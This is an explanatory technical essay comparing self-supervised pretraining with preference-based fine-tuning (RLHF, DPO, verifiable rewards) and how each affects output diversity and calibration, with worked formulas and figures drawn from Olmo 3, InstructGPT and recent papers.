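# Self-supervised pretraining and preference-based fine-tuning: where the feedback comes from and what happens to output diversity

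## How do pretraining and preference-based fine-tuning differ in what they learn from?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, it draws a token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so two runs on the same prompt can give different answers. A model's output distribution is the set of all answers it could give, each with its probability.

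Developers train a language model in two broad phases. In self-supervised pretraining, the model learns to predict existing text. The correct answer at each step is the next token of the document, so nobody has to label the data. A model that has been through only this phase is called a base model. Post-training covers everything afterwards, when developers push the model towards answers that people, or other models standing in for people, prefer. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) starts from the widely reported observation that post-trained models give less varied answers than the base models they came from. Whether preference feedback causes this, and whether the missing answers were worth keeping, depends in part on what the model learns from in each phase.

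### Learning from text

The pretraining loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, $T$ is the number of tokens, $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns. A token assigned a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, while a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula does not account for quality, so a page that repeats a myth counts as much as a page that corrects it.

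Olmo 3, a model family that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025, is a good running example. The models are small by 2026 standards, but their developers published the data and intermediate models from every stage of training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) list 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages supply 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs 14%, program code 7%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

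No one rated these documents one by one, but the team kept only English pages and removed spam and duplicates, which cut the web collection from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion. It then used an automatic quality classifier to help decide which pages to drop and which to repeat, up to seven times. The classifier's examples of good text included chatbot conversations. After the main run, the team trained the model on 100 billion tokens of maths, code and question answering, a stage called "midtraining". By the labels in the team's list, more than half of that material is synthetic, meaning that programs (mostly language models) generated it. Because of this selection and synthetic text, even the base model doesn't simply reflect what people have written.

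Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but on different text. Developers pair prompts with responses they would like to see and train the model to predict those responses. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) averages the loss over the response's tokens alone, with the prompt as context. Contractors wrote the responses for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chat assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports about 13,000 training prompts at this stage.

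Olmo 3 has far more examples, and models wrote the responses. The smaller Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, learned from 2,268,468 examples, with responses mainly from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Some prompts appear up to sixteen times with different responses. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a report on a later model in the same line, gives the size of this data as 45.4 billion tokens, including prompts, which is under 1% of the pretraining total. The Instruct model, which answers directly, starts from the fine-tuned Think model and trains on another 2.15 million examples.

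### Learning from choices

Imitation has limits as a training method. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A good model should know about the misconception but should not state it as fact in half of its answers. They add that it is often easier to get people to choose the better of two responses than to get experts to write good ones.

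Preference tuning works from such judgements. A rater sees a prompt $x$ with two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks one. The usual way to turn picks into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, called its reward, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Adding ten points to every response's score changes none of these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

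Nobody knows the true scores, so developers fit a reward model to estimate them. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it returns a single number for a prompt and response. Its loss is

$$L_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one the rater passed over, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collected comparisons. The fit improves as winners score further above losers. One function has to serve all the raters at once, including those who disagree.

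In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the model then has no text to copy. It writes its own response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm raises the probability of what scored well. Most versions aim at the following objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

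The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of its starting point, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The objective is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses generated by $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models agree, and swapping them generally changes its value. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model; for InstructGPT, β was 0.02.

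Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it maintains variety by guarding against collapse onto single high-reward answers. How well it maintains variety depends on the solution of the objective, which has an exact form. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning because scores on some public benchmarks had dropped, so training can use both kinds of signal at the same time.

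Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes it as close to supervised learning: the preference data trains the language model directly. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

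This loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, but it replaces the learned score with $s(y)$, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the reference model. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. A common variant divides each response's $s(y)$ by the response's length in tokens. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* uses this variant with a β of 5, which for a 250-token response is equivalent to a β of 5/250, or 0.02, in the original formula. Values of β from different papers are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula each paper uses.

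The last training stage for Olmo 3 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores the responses instead of a rater. For maths it compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code it runs tests, and for instructions such as a word limit it checks each constraint. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the training system credits each one according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If all of them succeed or all fail, the system discards the group because there is no difference to learn from. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty at this stage and reported that training stayed stable.

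### Where the judgements come from

The human feedback used to train InstructGPT came from about 40 contractors hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and roughly three quarters were under 35. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The instructions told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

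These labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. They had passed a screening test that included agreement with the researchers' own rankings. A separate group from the same vendors, hired without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time, which is some evidence that the screening did not create the consensus. Most comparisons in the training data had only one labeler, though, so they don't show whether another labeler would have disagreed.

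In OpenAI's earlier paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers choosing between two summaries agreed 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. The researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the cases first. Some of the disagreement evidently came from haste or oversight, and some may have come from differences in taste, but it is impossible to tell from the percentages alone how much came from each.

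A company with a popular product can also collect votes from its users, either as a thumbs up or down or as a choice between two answers shown side by side. Users know what they wanted from the answer, while a contractor has to guess. But the users who vote are self-selected and follow no common guidelines. InstructGPT's training used prompts from OpenAI's customers, but contractors judged the answers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor who sees only the prompt may misread what the customer wanted.

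By 2025 a developer could do without paid raters. Ettinger and colleagues describe none for the preference data of Olmo 3. For the Think model, they built 200,000 pairs by taking the preferred response from Qwen3 32B, a fairly capable model, and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of its size, so nobody had to compare the two texts. The Instruct model has 259,922 pairs. Some were made the same way, and for others GPT-4.1 judged responses from a range of models.

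At first, the judged pairs did no better than the team's older preference data, despite a stronger judge and stronger response writers. On benchmarks where the starting model averaged 51.9, the older data raised the average to 55.5 and the judged pairs raised it to 55.4. The team's explanation is that most responses had become good, so winner and loser hardly differed. Adding weak models to the mix and always taking the worst response as the loser raised the average to 57.4. The size rule alone gave 57.6, and the two together gave 60.4. The higher combined score suggests that the model learns different things from the two sources, although these benchmarks measure ability, not variety.

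AI judges tend to favor long answers. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. A model tuned on such pairs becomes wordy, so for the chat data the team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by 100 tokens or less. The size rule had the same bias, because larger models write more.

A program that checks answers gives two correct solutions the same score, even if one is written oddly. It works only where correctness can be checked. For open-ended chat prompts, the Olmo 3 team instead used another model, usually Qwen3 32B, to grade each response between 0 and 1. People still had a peripheral role. Users had written many of the prompts, and staff tried out candidate models by hand before choosing which to release.

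### How much each example can teach

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two responses therefore carries at most one bit, however long the responses are. A token is one entry from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more, and identifying it without context takes about 17 bits. Context makes most tokens easier to guess, and the information left over is the token's surprise, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. This is the pretraining loss with logarithms to base 2. A token given a probability of one half supplies one bit, and one given a probability of one in a thousand supplies about ten, so the model learns most from unusual wording.

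| Signal | Amount | Most that one item can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text, Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion tokens | about 17 bits per token, usually far less |
| Fine-tuning examples, Olmo 3 Think | 45.4 billion tokens, prompts included | the same, for tokens of the response |
| Rankings, InstructGPT | 33,207 prompts | 4.6 bits (4 responses) to 18.5 bits (9 responses) |
| Preference pairs, Olmo 3 | 200,000 (Think), 259,922 (Instruct) | 1 bit per pair |
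| Checked answers, Olmo 3 Think | 104,869 prompts, several responses each | 1 bit per response marked right or wrong |

The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time to save effort. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but they aren't independent, because ranking A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Nine responses without ties have 362,880 possible orders, so specifying one takes about 18.5 bits, roughly half the 36 bits that 36 independent binary choices would carry.

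Over a whole training run, pretraining supplies far more information than preference labels do. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pretraining text of Olmo 3 at 23.7 terabytes, counting four bytes per token. The information in that text takes up less space than the text itself. If each token carried one bit on average, a figure chosen only for illustration, pretraining would supply about 740 gigabytes. The labels on 200,000 preference pairs contain at most 25 kilobytes, and there are about thirty million pretraining tokens for every pair.

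Disagreement between raters further reduces the information in each preference label. If two raters agree 72% of the time, and each picks either response equally often, then one rater's choice provides about 0.14 bits of information about the other's. Verifiable rewards provide even less information per token. In one measurement from the Olmo 3 training runs, responses averaged 14,628 tokens, and a maths response of that length receives a single reward of 1 or 0.

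This arithmetic counts only the label, but a preference pair also contains two responses. In classic RLHF, those responses come mostly from the model in training or its immediate predecessor, so the label is nearly all that is new. The Olmo 3 pairs contain responses by other models, and DPO raises or lowers the probability of every token in them, so the model can also learn a good deal about how Qwen3 writes. However, the Olmo 3 team found that training its fine-tuned Think model to imitate more Qwen3 32B responses made it worse, while pairing the same kind of response with a worse one helped, so the contrast evidently taught the model something that the text alone did not.

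A few kilobytes of human judgement can change a model's entire output distribution, because a reward model extends those judgements to responses that no rater saw. The InstructGPT reward model learned from rankings on 33,207 prompts and then scored 256,000 sampled responses during reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

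Pretraining text and preference votes differ in the kind of information they contain, as well as in quantity. Suppose that 70 of 100 writers continue a sentence one way and 30 another. The training text contains both continuations in those proportions, and a model has to reproduce the proportions to predict the text well. If 100 raters instead compare the two continuations and split 70 to 30, their votes measure which one people think is better. The Bradley-Terry model records that split as a score gap of 0.85, which doesn't specify how often the tuned model should produce the less popular continuation. That frequency also depends on β and on how common the continuation was in the reference model.

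## Why does pretraining tend to keep rare outputs, and how well does it keep them?

Pretraining pushes a model to reproduce the proportions in its training text, and a standard identity explains why. Write $p$ for the distribution of the training text and $q$ for the model's distribution. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log q(x)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log p(x)] \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

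The left-hand side is the pretraining loss, or cross-entropy, averaged over all the text the source could supply. The first term on the right is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that minimising the loss therefore minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model, which is zero only when the two match.

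Suppose a prompt has three possible continuations, with true probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. The table gives the loss in nats (using natural logarithms) for models that assign too little probability to the 5% continuation and split the rest between the other two in the correct 70:25 ratio.

| Probability given to the 5% continuation | Loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.746 | 0 |
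| 1% | 0.787 | 0.041 |
| 0.1% | 0.894 | 0.148 |
| 0.0001% | 1.238 | 0.492 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

A model that assigns zero probability to the rare continuation has an infinite loss, because the continuation eventually appears in the data and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, is only 0.051 for the same model. The penalty in RLHF uses this reverse order, with the reference model in place of the data, so it penalizes missing outputs much less.

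This protection has two weaknesses. The penalty for missing an outcome is weighted by how often the outcome occurs, so it shrinks as outcomes get rarer. If a phrase has a true probability of one in a million and the model gives it one in a billion, the loss rises by about 0.000006 nats. The penalty is also small for giving probability to continuations that never occur in the data. Putting 5% of the model's probability on them adds only 0.051 nats to the loss. Pretraining therefore tends to spread probability over too many continuations.

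### A measure of variety

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, connect the loss to variety through the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent samples for the same prompt coincide:

$$C(p)=\sum_a p(a)^2$$

The collision probability for the three continuations is 0.49 + 0.0625 + 0.0025, or 0.555. Its inverse, 1.8, is the effective number of choices, because a distribution over $K$ equally likely outcomes has a collision probability of $1/K$. The collision ratio $R=C(q)/C(p)$ compares a model with its target. A ratio of 1 means the model repeats itself as often as the target does, a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than the target. Long texts almost never match exactly, so for these the researchers instead average a similarity score between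 0 and 1 over pairs of samples.

Their main theorem states that

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

A collision probability is the average of a number between 0 and 1 over pairs of samples. Two such averages can differ by no more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality caps that distance at the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions of pairs. That divergence is twice the one for single samples, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-sample KL divergence.

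The bound is loose. For the model in the table that gives the rare continuation 1%, it allows a gap of 0.20, but the actual gap is 0.045. The bound also weakens as responses get longer, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token response has a total divergence of one nat, and the theorem then limits the gap between two probabilities to at most 1, which is true of any two probabilities.

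A more serious problem for studying rare outputs is that a good collision ratio does not imply a good fit. A model that gives the three continuations 66.6%, 33.4% and 0% has a collision probability of 0.555 and therefore a ratio of 1, even though it never produces the rare continuation. Dropping the rare continuation and rescaling the original probabilities of the other two raises the ratio only to 1.10. Common outcomes dominate the sum of squares, so the collision ratio measures overall concentration but is poor at detecting missing tails.

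### Too narrow or too varied

The theorem describes a model close to its target. With limited data a model may be some way off, and Skobelev and colleagues work out in which direction. They imagine training the same model many times on fresh samples. Let $b$ be the average of the resulting distributions minus the target. The expected ratio is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1+\frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\text{variance}+\lVert b\rVert^2+2\,p\cdot b\Big]$$

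where the variance is the run-to-run variance of each outcome's probability, summed over outcomes. Variance and squared bias can't be negative, so both push towards repetition. The last term, which the researchers call alignment, can have either sign.

Variance is easiest to see in a model that copies the frequencies in its sample. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely and the model trains on six examples, split four, one and one. Its collision probability is 0.50, against a true value of 0.33. Another sample might favour a different outcome, so there is no bias on average, but every lopsided sample makes the model more repetitive. For such a model, the expected ratio of its collision probability to the true value is $1+(N-1)/n$, where $N$ is the effective number of choices and $n$ is the number of examples of that context. With 100 equally likely continuations and 1,000 examples, the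 ratio is 1.10. A neural network shares what it learns between contexts, so the formula does not apply to it exactly.

When a model is too spread out, alignment lowers the collision probability instead of raising it. For example, a model that has learned nothing yet might give each of the continuations in the 70/25/5 example a probability of one third. Squared bias then adds 0.222 to the collision probability and alignment subtracts 0.443, which leaves 0.333 and a ratio of 0.60. More training data shrinks all the terms if the model is flexible enough to fit the target and training succeeds.

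### Three experiments

Skobelev and colleagues first tested this on two artificial languages with known probabilities. They trained 20,000 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with 100 models at each of 100 dataset sizes for each language. For one language, the models started with random weights and a ratio of about 0.24. Models trained on 32,000 sequences were still too varied on average, but at most of the larger dataset sizes they were too repetitive. For the other language, the team first trained each model to favour 32 common tokens out of 50,000, which gave a starting ratio of 5.2. After 500 sequences the ratio was still 4.5. Run-to-run variance contributed more than the whole excess, and a negative alignment term offset part of that contribution.

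The second experiment used answers from two American surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, and from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. The researchers gave four models, each with at most 4 billion parameters, a description of a demographic group, a question and lettered answer options. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to the letters with the answers of respondents in that group, using only combinations of group and question with at least 60 people. They then fine-tuned the models on individual respondents' answers with the ordinary next-token loss.

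Three of the models began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, began near 1 but got worse after a small amount of tuning, with its ratio rising to 2.2 on the General Social Survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey.

The third experiment used CodeNet, a collection of programs that people submitted to programming contests. Each model wrote 32 Python programs per problem. The researchers measured how similar two programs were by counting the edits needed to turn one's syntax tree into the other's, ignoring comments and variable names.

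| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | Election Studies | CodeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 | 0.74 → 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 | 0.84 → 1.00 |
| gemma-3-4b | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 | 1.64 → 0.97 |

The table gives median collision ratios before tuning and after tuning on the full dataset. The survey result is stronger because the ratios stayed close to 1 for respondents whose answers the models had not trained on, and the whole distribution also moved closer to the human answers. The total variation distance from those answers fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11, depending on the model and survey. A typical tuned model therefore still misplaced 6 to 11 percentage points of probability.

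The CodeNet figures count only programs that parse as valid Python. These made up 13.5% of Qwen3.5-4B's output before tuning and 89.7% after. This model also reasoned before answering by default, while the smaller Qwen model did not. Qwen3.5-4B's starting ratio of 0.84 is therefore hard to compare with the others.

All four models had been instruction-tuned before the experiment began, so their starting ratios don't show the effect of pretraining alone, and three models' narrowness on surveys could have come from any earlier stage. The experiments do support the claims that the pretraining loss has no built-in tendency to reduce variety and that, with enough examples from a population, it can restore variety that a model lacks. A few thousand examples were enough for a choice between lettered options. The study did not test open-ended writing, which has far more possible answers.

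### Calibration before and after post-training

Calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies, provides separate evidence. Of the answers to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 70%, about 70% are correct.

The best-known finding is from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The pretrained GPT-4 was tested on a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The probabilities it gave to answers A to D closely matched how often answers with those probabilities were correct. This match, called calibration, was clearly worse after post-training. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a set of human exams, so the worse calibration did not reflect a general loss of ability.

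GPT-4 is old, but newer work on other models has found similar results. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models. They sampled 50 answers to each open-ended question, grouped the answers by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. This tests the output distribution itself, because an overconfident model's samples agree with each other more often than its accuracy justifies. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

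Their explanation is based on the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of its favourite answers on those questions would reduce the loss, and they argue that pretraining usually makes such easy improvements. The argument requires the model to be able to predict the distribution of its answers. Consistent with this, base models lost their calibration and became underconfident on maths problems when they reasoned step by step, because a model usually can't predict its final answer before it has done the working.

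The argument also covers supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining, but it does not cover preference tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base and supervised versions of Mistral-7B were better calibrated than the version that had also been through DPO, which was badly calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same contrast for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on identical data with each method. However, its DPO pairs were artificial, since the rejected response was a random wrong label or, for two of the datasets, an empty string. Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Zhu and colleagues named instruction tuning and synthetic data as main causes of poor calibration in a 2023 analysis.

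Preference tuning can damage calibration badly, but the damage is at least partly repairable. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a Llama-3.1-8B model tuned with DPO had a calibration error of 0.195, roughly a 20-point average gap between confidence and accuracy. Further fine-tuning designed to restore calibration cut the error to 0.024. In September 2026, the accepted view was still that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks and that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even where accuracy improves, as described in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

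Calibration research mostly uses questions with one right answer, so the minority answers that a calibrated model keeps are largely mistakes. The results are good evidence that pretraining makes probabilities track frequencies, but weaker evidence that it preserves useful variety, such as different plots for a story.

### Where the fit is poor

Even a base model that fit its training data perfectly would only match that data, which developers filter heavily, as the Olmo 3 team did. A dialect or opinion that is common among people but scarce in the filtered text is a rare output for a model trained on that text. If most of the answers to a question in the text are the same, a base model that fits the text well will mostly give that answer too.

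A close fit on average can also hide failures on rare cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where no pattern helps a model guess. It proves that a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share that appears only once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much probability belongs to unseen items. A model can learn Einstein's birthday because many pages mention it. For someone whose birthday appears in a single obituary, the model may produce a variety of plausible dates only because it does not know the right one.

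Long outputs raise the opposite problem. If a model puts 1% of its probability on stray tokens at each step, this raises its loss by only about 0.01 nats per token, but a 500-token text from it has a 99% chance of containing at least one stray token. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured the consequences in base models with about 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. If a model matched human text exactly, its average surprise per token would be the same for human text and for its own samples. The models' own samples had higher average surprise, and the gap widened as the text got longer.

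On Wikipedia passages and stories, the gap shrank so slowly with model size that, at the rate Cao and colleagues give as an example, a tenfold reduction would take ten billion times as much data. It shrank faster on programming problems. They attribute the difference to the tails of the distributions. Ordinary text always contains more words and ideas that a model has seen only once, and generating one of them can throw the rest of the text off course, whereas code contains fewer of them.

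Base models thus keep rare outputs but also add spurious ones. The usual remedies remove some of both. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning and lowering the sampling temperature (which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens) both reduced the spurious outputs. But both also made human text more surprising to the model, a sign that it covered less of what people write. In the largest models, tuning made the output less varied than it should have been.

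### Mode collapse and model collapse

In mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few responses when many would be acceptable. Skobelev and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any collision ratio above 1. Model collapse is a different process that happens over several generations of models, when each one trains on text its predecessor produced. It doesn't require preference feedback.

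Sampling alone can remove rare outputs. If a model with the 70/25/5 distribution produces 20 training examples for its successor, there is a 36% chance that none of them contains the 5% continuation. In that case, a successor that learns only from those examples cannot recover it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory for normal distributions (bell curves). The variance eventually falls to zero if each generation's data replaces the last, but settles at a positive level if new data is added to the original data. With 200 samples per generation, the paper's formula gives a level of about 99% of the original variance.

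Developers usually filter model-written text before adding it to training data. Qiao and colleagues prove that if each generation keeps only the samples closest to some preferred target, the variance falls to zero even when all the earlier data stays in the training set. They focus mainly on institutions such as hospitals, which can check synthetic records only against their own patients, but they note that selecting outputs by human preference has a similar effect. The same loss of variance can occur in base models when their training data includes synthetic text, as Olmo 3's did.

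## What does reinforcement learning on a reward do to a model's range of outputs?

The pretraining loss rises when a model leaves out something that occurs in the data. In reinforcement learning, how much variety remains depends instead on the reward scores and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The objective that combines them has an exact solution, but training may stop short of it or narrow the outputs more than it requires.

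### Reward without a penalty

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. All four are good answers, and the reference model's average reward is 0.97.

Average reward can't exceed the highest score, and it reaches that score only if the model never gives a lower-scoring response. Without a penalty, the best model therefore never produces C or D. Any split between A and B earns the same average reward, including one that leaves out B. If A scored 1.001 instead of 1.0, the best model would answer A every time.

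Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and attribute it to the training objective itself. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible response, the optimal model would still produce only the highest-scoring responses. They cite cases from translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code in which maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied. They concede that a user who wants a translation may care only about the best one. But a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and a model's most likely output is often poor.

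### The optimum with a penalty

Written out for a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

To find its maximum, define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

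Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))+\beta\log Z$. When this replaces $r(y)$ in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. DPO relies on the same rearrangement. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that DPO uses the exact solution to eliminate the reward, and that $\beta\log Z$ cancels because the loss compares two responses to the same prompt.

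| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.000013 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.000006 |
| Effective number of choices | | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The last row is the inverse of the collision probability. At β = 0.01, the optimum gives almost no probability to two good responses that made up 30% of the reference model's output, in return for raising the average reward from 0.97 to almost 1.

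The penalty allows this because reverse KL rises only a little when the model drops outputs. Dropping C and D and rescaling A and B gives a divergence of $-\log 0.7$, or 0.36 nats. At β = 0.01, the resulting penalty is 0.0036 on the reward scale, less than the 0.03 gain in average reward. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be 0.036, more than the gain, so the optimum keeps a good share of both C and D.

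### Reward gaps and ties

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw their main results from the ratio between two responses. $Z$ cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

The ratio between two responses' probabilities thus grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards. If two responses are equally likely in the reference model, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward one 2.7 times as likely at β = 0.1 and 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the factor is above $10^{43}$.

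Under the same formula, a small β can nearly eliminate a response that a minority of raters prefer. A 70:30 split between raters, as in the earlier example, gives a score gap of 0.85. With equal reference probabilities, the optimum reproduces the 70:30 split at β = 1. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it makes the preferred response about $2.5\times10^{18}$ times as likely as the other. The effect is the same whether the gap comes from a real difference in quality, a difference in taste or an error in the reward model.

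When two responses have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and they keep their reference ratio, whatever the value of β. In every column of the table, A and B stay at 4 to 3 and C and D at 2 to 1. When a program marks answers right or wrong, all the correct ones get the same reward, so the optimum scales up their probabilities by the same factor. If half of a model's answers are correct and one unusual correct solution appears once in a thousand samples, the optimum can raise it to at most two in a thousand.

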